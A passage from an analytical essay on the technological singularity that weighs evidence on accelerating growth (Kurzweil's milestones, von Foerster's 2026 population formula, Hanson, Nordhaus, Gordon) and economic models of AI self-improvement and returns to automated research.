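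That is a fair answer to Kelly, but it defines the singularity by how people experience the change, not by the shape of the growth curve. In the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, available on the Kurzweil Library's site, Kurzweil says that growth will stay finite and will only appear to rupture history to people who have not enhanced themselves. People who had merged with their machines would presumably see no rupture, so whether a singularity happens would depend partly on the observer.

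Kelly thinks nobody would notice the singularity until after it had happened. He compares it to the invention of language, and imagines a caveman by the fire trying to convince his friends that they are talking. But language presumably developed over many generations, which is why no one could have noticed. A hard takeoff in 100 hours would be difficult to miss, so the comparison is convincing only to someone who already expects a slow change.

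### What kind of fault it is

Szabo is the critic who used the word "incoherent", but most of his arguments do not show a contradiction. He says that exponential growth must level off and that unpredictability is nothing new. He also says that general intelligence may not exist, and that even if it does, specialised machines would beat a general one in the marketplace. If these points are right, the singularity is false or trivial rather than incoherent, because an idea has to make sense before it can be false. His claim about specialised machines has held up badly. A single language model now translates, writes programs and answers legal questions, though a dedicated chess program still beats it easily at chess. Companies build products on such models that would once have needed a separate program for each task.

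Some claims about the singularity do contradict each other. An exponential curve never becomes vertical, and no one can make precise forecasts past a point where prediction fails completely. These contradictions appear mostly when people combine the strong claims of different schools, a mixture Yudkowsky called "Singularity paste". The main authors avoid them. Vinge used hardware trends to estimate when superhuman minds would arrive, and did not extend the trends beyond that point. Kurzweil makes forecasts up to 2045, but he has said that seeing past the horizon is difficult, not impossible.

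The word's main fault is ambiguity, which harms arguments on both sides. A supporter can present a chart of computing power as evidence of accelerating change, then treat it as proof that an intelligence explosion is coming. A critic can prove that nothing grows to infinity and wrongly conclude that this refutes Vinge. Tyler complained that the shifting meanings make the idea hard to criticize. He proposed returning to Good's term "intelligence explosion", or using "revolution", which historians already use for farming and industry.

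His second suggestion supports the defenders more than he intended. "Industrial Revolution" is a vague term too. Historians disagree about when it started and whether it was sudden enough to deserve the name, but nobody concludes that factories did not transform Britain. A vague term can still name something real. This defence answers the charge of vagueness but not the charge of ambiguity, because historians of the Industrial Revolution are at least arguing about the same events.

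The remedy for ambiguity is to use narrower terms, and many of the idea's defenders have done so. Bostrom says at the start of *Superintelligence* (2014) that the book is not about the "miscellaneous notions" grouped under the name of the singularity. *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*, an early version of a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, lists accelerating change, the limit to prediction and the intelligence explosion as separate meanings, and discusses only the last. In the published chapter, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) defend the claims that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and that vastly superhuman AI would then probably follow. Their employer, the Singularity Institute, gave up the word altogether in 2013, though partly because it had sold its Singularity Summit to Singularity University.

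The new terms are still vague, since neither "vastly" nor "substantial" has a number attached. But each claim can now fail separately. If machines reached the human level in 2040 and stayed only slightly above it for the next sixty years, despite every effort to improve them, the first claim would be right and the second wrong.

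## Has technological change been accelerating?

Accelerating change is the easiest of the separate claims to check, because it concerns the past. Nordmann denied it based on his family's history and a few examples. Other writers have tried to measure it using lists of milestones, population figures and estimates of world output.

For a singularity, "accelerating" has to mean that the doubling time keeps shrinking, and not just that each year adds more than the last.

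### Kurzweil's milestones

In the Kurzweil chart that Kelly criticised, the horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one on the list. For example, if one milestone happened 100 million years ago and the next happened 60 million years ago, the first is plotted at 100 million across and 40 million up. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step is a factor of ten. The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present, and Kurzweil takes this as evidence that evolution and technology form one accelerating process.

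Critics such as Theodore Modis, a physicist who makes forecasts with S-curves, and the biologist P. Z. Myers object that the line comes from the choice of milestones and the logarithmic axes. The objection is largely right, though the axes alone would not produce the slope. Someone who picked one event every 100 million years would get a flat line on the same axes. The slope appears when the list gets denser towards the present. Kurzweil's list has some two dozen events spread over eight powers of ten, or about three for each power. Anyone who picks three events from the last hundred years, three from the nine hundred before that, and so on, will get roughly the same line, whatever happened in those years. People tend to choose this way because they know and care more about recent events. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose own list converged on about 2040, admitted that the pattern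 might only reflect how human memory allots space to the past.

Kurzweil replied by plotting fifteen lists compiled by other people, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists differed on which events mattered and when they happened, but all showed the same trend. This answers the charge that he picked the events to suit himself, but not the charge of bias towards the recent past, because the compilers were all modern people looking back from nearly the same date.

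Modis had collected most of these lists himself for a 2002 paper, and he drew the opposite conclusion from them. He assumed that all the milestones were equally important, so a shorter gap between them meant that complexity was rising faster. He then fitted both an exponential and an S-curve, and preferred the S-curve, on which the rate of change had already peaked and would now decline. His fit also implied that the universe was about halfway through its life, which is a good reason not to rely on it either.

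The chart also cannot show when a singularity would occur. Suppose milestones were converging on 2045, with each interval half as long as the last, and three of them fell in 1885, 1965 and 2005. On a chart drawn in 2005, a very old milestone would have a wait until the next one of about half its age, but the 1965 milestone would be forty years old with a wait of forty years, so the line would bend at its recent end. A line that stays straight to its recent end puts the singularity at the date the chart is drawn, which is why Drum could extend it to his own time.

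Some of the acceleration is real, whichever events are chosen. The early steps of evolution were hundreds of millions of years apart, while printing, the steam engine and the computer came much closer together. But this shows only that people change their tools faster than natural selection changes bodies, and the chart has just a handful of points for the last century.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

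Counting people avoids the problem of choosing milestones. In Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, three researchers at the University of Illinois collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth. The three suspected that people are different, because they communicate and can form coalitions against nature, so a larger population might grow faster per head. They fitted this formula, with N the number of people and t the year:

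N = 179,000,000,000 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the hyperbola that solves dx/dt = x², with different units. Each doubling takes about half of the time that remains before the denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026. That date is a Friday and von Foerster's birthday, but the fit was far too imprecise to pick out a day, with a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

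For 1975, the time remaining is 51.87 years. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives 49.9, and dividing 179 billion by 49.9 gives 3.6 billion people. For 2023, the time remaining is 3.87 years, and the same steps give 46.9 billion people.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
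| 2023 | 46.9 | 8.1 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

The last population figure comes from *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong*, in Hindustan Times, reports that researchers met in Vienna that day for a "Doomsday Conference". The formula is wrong even allowing for its margin of error. If the end date moves five and a half years later and the other constants stay the same, the formula still predicts about 33 billion people on November 13, 2026.

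The formula did well for three decades. The historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true*, notes that it was more accurate than most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s, and that population began to fall below its predictions in about 1993. The same report calls the predicted growth exponential, but the formula predicted faster growth than that. Exponential growth of 2 per cent a year from 1960 would have given about 11 billion people by 2026, an overestimate but a plausible one.

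The fit failed because the growth rate stopped rising with the number of people. The formula implies growth of 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 and over 14 per cent in 2020, which would have required more than half of all women of childbearing age to give birth that year. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the early 1960s, just after the paper appeared, and is now below 1 per cent. The rate fell as fewer children died, more women went to school and had access to contraception, and couples chose smaller families. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960.

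Von Foerster and his colleagues had proposed exactly that. They wrote that a "peoplo-stat", a control on population that works like a thermostat, would have to cut the birth rate by about half. In their subtitle, they said only that population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown" over the previous two thousand years. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls from discussing the paper with von Foerster that he meant it partly as a joke about the hopelessness of models that assume nothing will change. The paper supports this memory, because von Foerster and his colleagues also ran the formula backwards and dated the first human being to about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

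Later data also weaken the claim that one curve covered two millennia. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds that this hyperbola describes population only from about 1700 to 2000. Growth before 1700 followed a much slower curve, and he attributes the change to industry and fossil fuels. He then predicts a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. That already looks doubtful, because the United Nations' count has passed it and its demographers expect growth until the 2080s. (Yakovenko fitted the World Bank's figures, which run slightly lower.)

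For most of history, population and technology were closely linked. Better farming fed more people, who lived about as poorly as before, and more people had more ideas. The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that this loop explains why population grew faster as it got larger. The loop broke when rich families began to spend new wealth on comfort and schooling and had fewer children. After that, population was no longer a measure of technology, so the slowdown in population growth that made the forecast fail does not show that technology slowed too. Economists have to look at output to test whether it did.

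### Steps or a curve

Hanson thinks that output grew in steps. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years. In his account the economy grows at a steady exponential rate for a very long time, then switches to a much faster steady rate. His article in IEEE Spectrum gives the doubling times as roughly 250,000 years for hunters, 900 years for farmers and 15 years for industry. Farming was thus about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 60 times as fast as farming. Another jump of that size would bring the doubling time down to between three weeks and three months. (Hanson's article gives a week to a month, which is faster than his own factors imply.)

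On this view, technological change has accelerated enormously, but only in two jumps, with no acceleration between them. A smooth curve fitted through the jumps would mislead anyone who extended it. Hanson also fitted a hyperbola to the data. His best one missed by 10 per cent on average and went to infinity in 2004, while his exponential steps missed by less than 2 per cent. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the steps, because a model with eight adjustable numbers will nearly always fit better than one with two or three.

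These percentages also rest on poor data. Nobody recorded world output before modern times, so the economist Bradford DeLong estimated it from population, assuming that income per person had hardly changed. For the hunters, Hanson had two population figures based largely on genetic evidence. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, argued in 2020 that the early numbers are too close to guesswork to show whether growth followed steps or a smooth curve.

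In Hanson's preferred version of the model, the shift to industry is still under way, and the economy is heading for a doubling time of about six years. Growth has not moved in that direction. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund projected world growth of 3.3 per cent for the year, a rate at which output doubles in 21 years. The model also implied, by analogy with earlier eras, that the next jump might have come in 1976 or 1996.

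David Roodman defends the smooth curve. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, he fitted a model to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BC. In the model, a larger economy grows faster, and random shocks produce good and bad centuries. In a typical run, output becomes infinite in about 2047, close to Kurzweil's 2045. Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the model leaves something out, such as the natural resources that growth uses up, and not as a forecast. He concluded that the long-run path of the economy is less stable than the last century makes it look.

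The random shocks in Roodman's model improve on von Foerster's method, because a few slow decades no longer refute the model by themselves. But the slowdown has now lasted a long time. World output grew about eightfold between 1960 and 2023, so on a hyperbola its growth rate should have risen considerably. Instead it fell from over 5 per cent a year in the 1960s to about 3 per cent in the 2010s. Part of the fall is due to slower population growth, which also broke the feedback loop in von Foerster's model. For output to follow Roodman's curve, something would have to replace population growth, and the obvious candidate is machines that do the work of additional people.

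### Why faster computers need not mean faster growth

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus asks how an approaching singularity would appear in economic statistics. He calculates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year from 1940 to 2014, yet growth in the economy as a whole did not accelerate.

His explanation is that information cannot replace goods such as food. The effect of cheap computing depends on how readily people substitute it for other things, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If the price of computing halves and people buy three times as much, they spend one and a half times as much on it, and computing takes a growing share of the economy. If they buy only one and a half times as much, their spending falls by a quarter. Computing then becomes a smaller share of the economy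 even as it improves, and growth comes to depend on haircuts, housing and nursing, which improve slowly.

Nordhaus checked this against 89 categories of American consumer spending between 1929 and 2012. In general, people spent a smaller share of their money on the things whose prices had fallen most, so consumer spending is not moving the economy towards a singularity. In any case, he shows that growth without limit could come only from the production side, if businesses could substitute information for workers and materials easily enough. He found that capital was taking a rising share of income and that information technology was a rising share of capital, but he did not find that productivity or wages were growing faster. Even the trends in the right direction would take about a century to reach the levels his model requires. He concluded that "the Singularity is not near".

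These tests are the most useful in the dispute because anyone can repeat them as new figures come in. Their weakness is that they measure how well past computers replaced people, and those computers needed people to operate them. A machine that could do all of a worker's tasks would be a much closer substitute. Nordhaus accepts this and thinks productivity would probably accelerate greatly if computers could do anything a person can.

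### The American slowdown

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argues that technological change has slowed. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he calculates that American output per hour grew by 1.8 per cent a year from 1870 to 1920, 2.8 per cent from 1920 to 1970, and 1.6 per cent from 1970 to 2014. Over fifty years, annual growth of 2.8 per cent multiplies output per hour by about 4, while growth of 1.6 per cent multiplies it by about 2.2.

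Gordon attributes this to the kinds of inventions people made. Electricity, running water, the car and antibiotics changed almost every part of life, and a country can make each of these changes only once. He argues that the large advances since 1970 have been mostly in entertainment, communication and computing. Computers brought a revival between about 1994 and 2004, but it faded.

Defenders of acceleration reply that the statistics miss much of what computers do, since a free map or encyclopedia adds almost nothing to measured output. Gordon answers that the old statistics missed even more, including most of the value of the fall in child deaths. In 2017 the economist Chad Syverson estimated that the output lost to the slowdown after 2004 was far greater than most estimates of the value of free digital services. So bad measurement probably hides some growth, but not enough to turn the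 slowdown into an acceleration.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues offered a different explanation in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which the American Economic Review published in 2020. They measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate in a field by the number of people doing research in it. For computer chips, the growth rate had held steady for decades, as Moore's law describes, but doubling the number of components on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found that research productivity across the American economy halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growth constant.

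This finding counts against Kurzweil's law that each advance makes the next one easier. Smooth exponential growth may depend on rapidly rising research effort, and it would slow if the number of researchers stopped rising. The result depends on how progress is measured, however. Bloom and colleagues count every doubling of the number of transistors on a chip as the same amount of progress. In the early 1970s a doubling added a few thousand transistors, and today it adds tens of billions, so in absolute terms each researcher achieves far more than before. Their measure is the right one for an argument about growth rates. Even by that measure, growth could still speed up if something other than people began to do the research.

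American productivity has improved recently, though the figures are noisy. In the third quarter of 2025, output per hour in businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent, but it was only 1.9 per cent higher than a year earlier. In February 2026, before the government had published complete figures for 2025, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. He thought AI was beginning to contribute. Even if he was right, growth in 2025 only matched the pace that Gordon found for the fifty years up to 1970, and it would take several more such years to distinguish a new trend from another revival like that of the 1990s.

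### What to count, and since when

These writers disagree less about the facts than their conclusions suggest, because they count different things.

Counts of inventions and discoveries tend to show steady exponential growth. Hanson cites figures from the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, who found in 1963 that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750. Important discoveries doubled only every 20 years, while the number of American engineers doubled every 10. At those rates, sixty years would bring 16 times as many journals and 64 times as many engineers, but only 8 times as many important discoveries. Growth is slower when the standard for what counts is stricter. The figures for engineers and discoveries agree well with what Bloom and colleagues found half a century later.

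Computing power has grown far faster than anything else on this list, but whether that growth is accelerating depends on which computers one counts. Nordhaus expected supercomputers to reach a billion billion operations a second by 2017, though the growth rate he quotes would have got them there in 2020. The first publicly ranked machine to do it was Frontier, in 2022, so growth in supercomputer speed has slowed. Meanwhile, the computing used to train the largest AI models has grown four- or fivefold a year since about 2010, much faster than before, mainly because companies bought more chips.

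Judged by some of its effects on daily life, technological change appears to have slowed. Life expectancy in the United States rose by 21 years between 1900 and 1950, by nearly 9 between 1950 and 2000, and by about 2 between 2000 and 2024. Airliners fly no faster than the Boeing 707 did in 1958. But the way people communicate has changed dramatically since the 1950s, so the answer depends on which examples are chosen.

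The answer depends just as much on the period. Growth in world output sped up between 1700 and 1970 by any measure, was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003 in the figures Hanson used, and has slowed since the 1960s. In the United States, growth sped up in the decade to 2004 and slumped in the decade to 2014. Growth has clearly accelerated over the last ten thousand years, but most of that acceleration came before computers. There is very little sign of acceleration outside computing in the last fifty years, the period that matters most to a forecast for 2045.

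None of this rules out a sudden change in the future. Hanson points out that a faster kind of growth may exist on a small scale long before it noticeably affects the economy's overall growth. Suppose a new industry makes up a thousandth of an economy that otherwise grows by 3 per cent a year, and the industry doubles every year. In each of the first three years it adds less than half a percentage point to growth, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. In the seventh year it adds more than the rest of the economy does. But Hanson also notes that processes growing much faster than the economy almost always slow down as they become a large part of it, because they run short of what the rest of the economy supplies.

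## Can self-improvement produce a sudden break?

A machine that improved itself could break the economic trends of the last fifty years, whatever their causes, but only if each improvement made the next one come sooner. In his 1998 contribution to the debate on Vinge's singularity, Hanson used an example about an engineer to question whether improvements would speed up in this way.

### The engineer who redesigns itself

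Hanson's engineer repeatedly redesigns itself to be 1 per cent smarter. Suppose that an engineer who is 1 per cent smarter works 1 per cent faster, and that every redesign takes the same amount of work. Each redesign then takes about 1 per cent less time than the one before. As in the speed explosion, these times have a finite sum. If the first redesign takes a week, the sum is 101 weeks, so the engineer becomes infinitely intelligent in a little under two years.

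Hanson objected that engineers make the easiest improvements first, so each further 1 per cent takes more work. If the work grows by 1 per cent with every redesign, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed. Every redesign then takes a week, and intelligence doubles about every 70 weeks. If the work grows by 2 per cent, the first doubling takes about 100 weeks, the second 200 and the third 400, so the engineer keeps improving without an explosion.

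Hanson thought real learning looks more like this. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so extra years of study bring less and less. Average scores on intelligence tests rose steadily through the twentieth century but did not accelerate. Chip designers had better computers every year, yet Moore's law kept its old pace because chips became harder to design as the tools improved. These cases show that feedback doesn't always make progress accelerate. They are weaker evidence about machines that design machines, since human brains still did part of the work in each case.

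A simple model covers all these cases. Let A be a machine's ability, and suppose that its growth rate is proportional to A^k. The exponent k is positive if greater ability speeds up improvement more than growing difficulty slows it down, and negative if the reverse is true. The table shows three machines that all start at a rate of one doubling a year.

| | k = −0.5 | k = 0 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
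| First doubling | 1.2 years | 1 year | 10 months |
| Second doubling | 1.7 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| Tenth doubling | 27 years | 1 year | 2 weeks |
| All ten doublings | 89 years | 10 years | 2.8 years |
| Ability becomes infinite | never | never | after 2.9 years |

Ten doublings multiply ability by about a thousand. One of the three machines completes them in under three years and another takes a lifetime, but an observer could hardly tell the three apart during the first doubling.

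The threshold between fading and explosive growth is at k = 0, but growth just above it can look like ordinary exponential growth for a long time. With k = 0.05, the formula reaches infinity after 29 years, yet the first thousandfold gain takes eight and a half years, compared with ten at k = 0.

### Allen, Chollet and Thorstad

The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued for a negative k in a 2011 article for MIT Technology Review, "The Singularity Isn't Near". They described a "complexity brake", meaning that as scientists learn more about a natural system such as the brain, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. Allen and Greaves thought that human-level software would require a deep scientific understanding of the mind. They expected people to still be wondering at the end of this century whether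 the singularity was near.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain cannot be as complicated as they supposed, because its design must fit in the genome. He put the compressed genome at about 50 million bytes, perhaps half of it for the brain. He also denied that software improves slowly. Between 1988 and 2003, faster computers sped up solving one benchmark of planning problems by a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms sped it up by a further factor of 43,000.

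Kurzweil's genome argument puts an upper limit on the length of the instructions for growing a brain, but short instructions can produce something very hard to understand. His argument about software was stronger. Language models now write working programs, and they were built without the theory of the mind that Allen and Greaves thought essential, so the lack of one did not hold back progress as they expected. But their general point that each step takes more effort than the last agrees with what Bloom and colleagues measured across the economy.

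In his 2017 essay "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion", François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, questioned whether a machine can increase its intelligence on its own. He argued that a mind works only as part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive a week, and most of what people can do depends on language, books and tools that others made. If only the brain improves, the rest of the system limits what it can do. Chollet's main example is science, which already uses its own results to work better. In his view, it has advanced at a steady pace despite an enormous increase in the number of scientists.

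Yudkowsky replied that real environments have a lot in common, so a better mind can do better in nearly all of them, as humans do better than chimpanzees. This is a good answer to the claim that general intelligence doesn't exist, but it doesn't answer the point about limits. Whether those limits matter depends on the task. An AI program that works on AI research already has the books, and its environment consists largely of software and computers, which it can use directly. Chollet's argument is stronger for biology or engineering, where a clever program still has to wait for laboratory work. In AI research, the argument's strength depends on whether the need for computing power and experiments slows the program down.

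The philosopher David Thorstad argued in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (Philosophical Studies, 2024) that very few processes accelerate for long, so anyone who expects self-improvement to do so needs strong evidence. He pointed to falling research productivity, single slow steps that can hold up a whole process, and limits on energy and materials. He also cited work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only roughly linear gains in tasks such as chess and weather forecasting.

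The chess example depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one at any level of play. A program whose rating rises by the same amount every year therefore multiplies its odds against any fixed opponent by the same factor each year. Chalmers's rescaling problem applies here too, and it weakens the critic's argument.

Falling research productivity doesn't settle the matter either. If software that is twice as good makes each researcher half as productive, but also lets a company run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, the two effects cancel and k is zero. The outcome depends on which effect is larger. Thorstad was right that by 2024 the idea's best-known philosophical defenders had done little to measure this, though economists have since tried.

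### Machines that help to build machines

Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, so feedback alone is not new, but machines now do more of the work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) collected the evidence for this change in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The group includes academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies trying to automate their own research.

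At Anthropic, AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80 per cent in May 2026. With only high-level human supervision, they completed 1 per cent of research and development in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August.

Both figures are Anthropic's own. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, explains how the company calculated the second. Anthropic sorted its work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and used its own models to rate how far machines had taken over each one. It published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings.

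Anthropic has also reported that it found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. This is consistent with the other figures. If machines did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 74 per cent as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, the remaining work would also have to go about one and a half times as fast.

Staff estimates of their own productivity are even less reliable. In a survey that Anthropic published in 2026, its technical staff put the gain from AI at about fourfold, while a wider survey of technical workers by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, put it at 1.4 to 2 times. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers worked on real tasks for which AI tools were randomly allowed or forbidden. They believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they took 19 per cent longer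 when they could use them. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

The feedback exists and has become much stronger in two years, but the company figures do not show that it has passed the threshold.

### Does the loop sustain itself?

To test this, economists estimate the returns to research, usually written r, which is the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles once. Suppose machines do all the research, and doubling software quality doubles the research labour that the same chips can supply. If r is 1, doubling the effort improves software just enough to double the effort again, and progress continues at a steady pace. If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, as it does when k is positive.

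Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson introduced this ratio to the debate in a 2025 report for Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then estimated how fast an explosion might be. Ege Erdil and colleagues had already studied chess programs, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later compared several areas of AI. Tadepalli compares their results with his own.

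| Estimate | Area | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
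| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several areas | none given | 1 to 4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend well below it. Google DeepMind's report *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reasonably concludes that the returns may be high enough for hyperbolic growth, but that the evidence is not conclusive.

All these estimates share a weakness, because they come from years in which companies were also using far more computing power, and some software improvements work only at large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations. Efficiency improved nearly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but they found that only a factor of about 2.6 of that gain did not depend on scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, software might improve much more slowly than it has.

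Tadepalli's inputs show how much this matters. Research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year. His preferred measure of software efficiency is the price of running a model that reaches a fixed score on science questions. By that measure, efficiency grew 3.2-fold a year, which gives an r of about 1.4. If he had used only the part of Gundlach's gain that doesn't depend on scale, the estimated growth would have been 9 per cent a year and r would be about 0.1. He pools these with two other estimates to get 1.07.

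He also finds it implausible that enough first-year students could replace any brilliant researcher, as the usual model assumes. His own model requires machines to become cheaper to run quickly enough and to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. If only the first condition holds, the people who do the remaining tasks limit the pace of research. If only the second holds, a fixed number of automated researchers has to cover more and more tasks.

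Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. In another 37 per cent, only the cost of running the machines prevented an explosion. He warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and on data that are often poor.

His model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. According to the research group Epoch AI, about 90 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI used for research in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. If an experiment takes a thousand chips for a week, a laboratory with ten thousand chips can run ten a week, no matter how many automated researchers propose them. Better researchers would choose better experiments or learn the same thing from smaller ones, but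 nobody knows how much computing power that could save.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, showed that whether software alone can produce an explosion depends on how easily research labor can replace computing power. If it can do so easily, an explosion is possible. If it can't, a fixed stock of chips limits research effort, and an explosion could happen only if research were already so productive that human researchers alone could set one off. Whitfill and Wu tested this with data from four AI companies. Computing power looked easy to replace when they counted it directly, but almost impossible to replace when they assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. They could not tell from the data which assumption is right.

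*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI makes its own progress speed up even if the number of researchers and chips stays fixed. The paper tests for this using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It estimates that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those points must roughly double research effort, and the paper puts the threshold at about 15 per cent more effort per point.

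They compared this threshold with Anthropic's record. Claude Opus 4.8, released in 2026, scores 16 points higher than the company's February 2025 model, which came out when the benefit of AI to programmers was not clearly above zero. If Anthropic's staff have since become four times as productive, as they say, their productivity rose by about 9 per cent per point. To reach the threshold, it would have had to rise more than ninefold over the same 16 points.

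Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough, and they think even the fourfold figure is probably too high. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the whole gain had come with the last eight points, it would average 19 per cent a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the effect of each point has been growing, so their result describes the recent past better than it predicts the next two years.

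### From acceleration to a break

A process that sustains itself can still be slow, and it can stop early. Chan and colleagues work through a fast case, averaging the estimates of Ho and Whitfill to get a model in which the growth rate of software quality, A, is proportional to A^0.39. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as recent estimates suggest, each later one takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, software would be about 370 times as good as at the start and progress ten times as fast, so a year's progress at the original rate would take about five weeks. About two months later the formula gives infinite quality, so it must fail before then, and Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1.

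This speed depends on the difference between how strongly progress responds to more researchers and how quickly ideas get harder to find, so the ratio of the two, r, does not determine it alone. Chan and colleagues use 1.40 for the first and 1.01 for the second. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, uses 0.4 and 0.32, with wide uncertainty. The ratios are similar, at about 1.4 and 1.25, but the exponent k is only 0.08 with the *GATE* values. With the same first doubling, progress would then take more than six years to become ten times as fast, and by that point software would have to be about three trillion times as good. Software might well reach a limit long before that.

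The faster case also rests on a generous assumption. A response of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that doubling them makes progress at most twice as fast, because researchers duplicate each other's work, and Tadepalli builds that limit into his model. In 2025, Davidson and Houlden tried to allow for such uncertainties. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. Their figures assume that machines have already taken over AI research, and many of the inputs are guesses.

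Some accelerations would be temporary, and Cunningham and colleagues call these growth spurts. Suppose that training a model requires two processes that cost the same, and that machines can improve only one of them. If they make it a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls by almost half, and further work on that process saves almost nothing. Machines are likely to help most with problems where a program can quickly check the answer, such as making code run faster. They may help much less with deciding which new idea is worth a year of work.

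For the same reason, Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow skills that speed up AI research from the broad ones that matter to the economy. A program could become superhuman at optimising other programs but improve only slowly at running a hospital. That would be an explosion by Chalmers's definition, which concerns growth in a single capacity, but people outside the laboratories might notice little at first.

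In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists list these and other reasons why an acceleration might not last. They find none of the reasons overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That position is reasonable, but it is much weaker than expecting such an acceleration. In a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median AI researcher gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence.

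For the world to change suddenly, the effects would also have to spread quickly. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, argued that a new technology can make the whole economy grow explosively only if it greatly raises the return on the worst investment that anyone still makes, which means improving almost every kind of capital at once. Generating electricity for free would not be enough, because most of what customers pay for is delivery. At the time, Hanson could not see how any single invention would meet this condition, but he thought that many inventions together might do so in about 150 years. Machines that could do most human jobs come closer to meeting it than anything he considered then, but they would still need power stations, factories and permits.

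Feedback could also work more slowly through the economy, as better AI earns money, which pays for more chips, which make better AI. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that feedback outside software might take 5 to 20 years to transform society, while the software loop might take months. This slower feedback would not require superintelligence and could change the world as much as Good expected. But a change spread over 20 years would be closer to Brooks's period than to Vinge's hundred hours.

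## How an event could be told from a period

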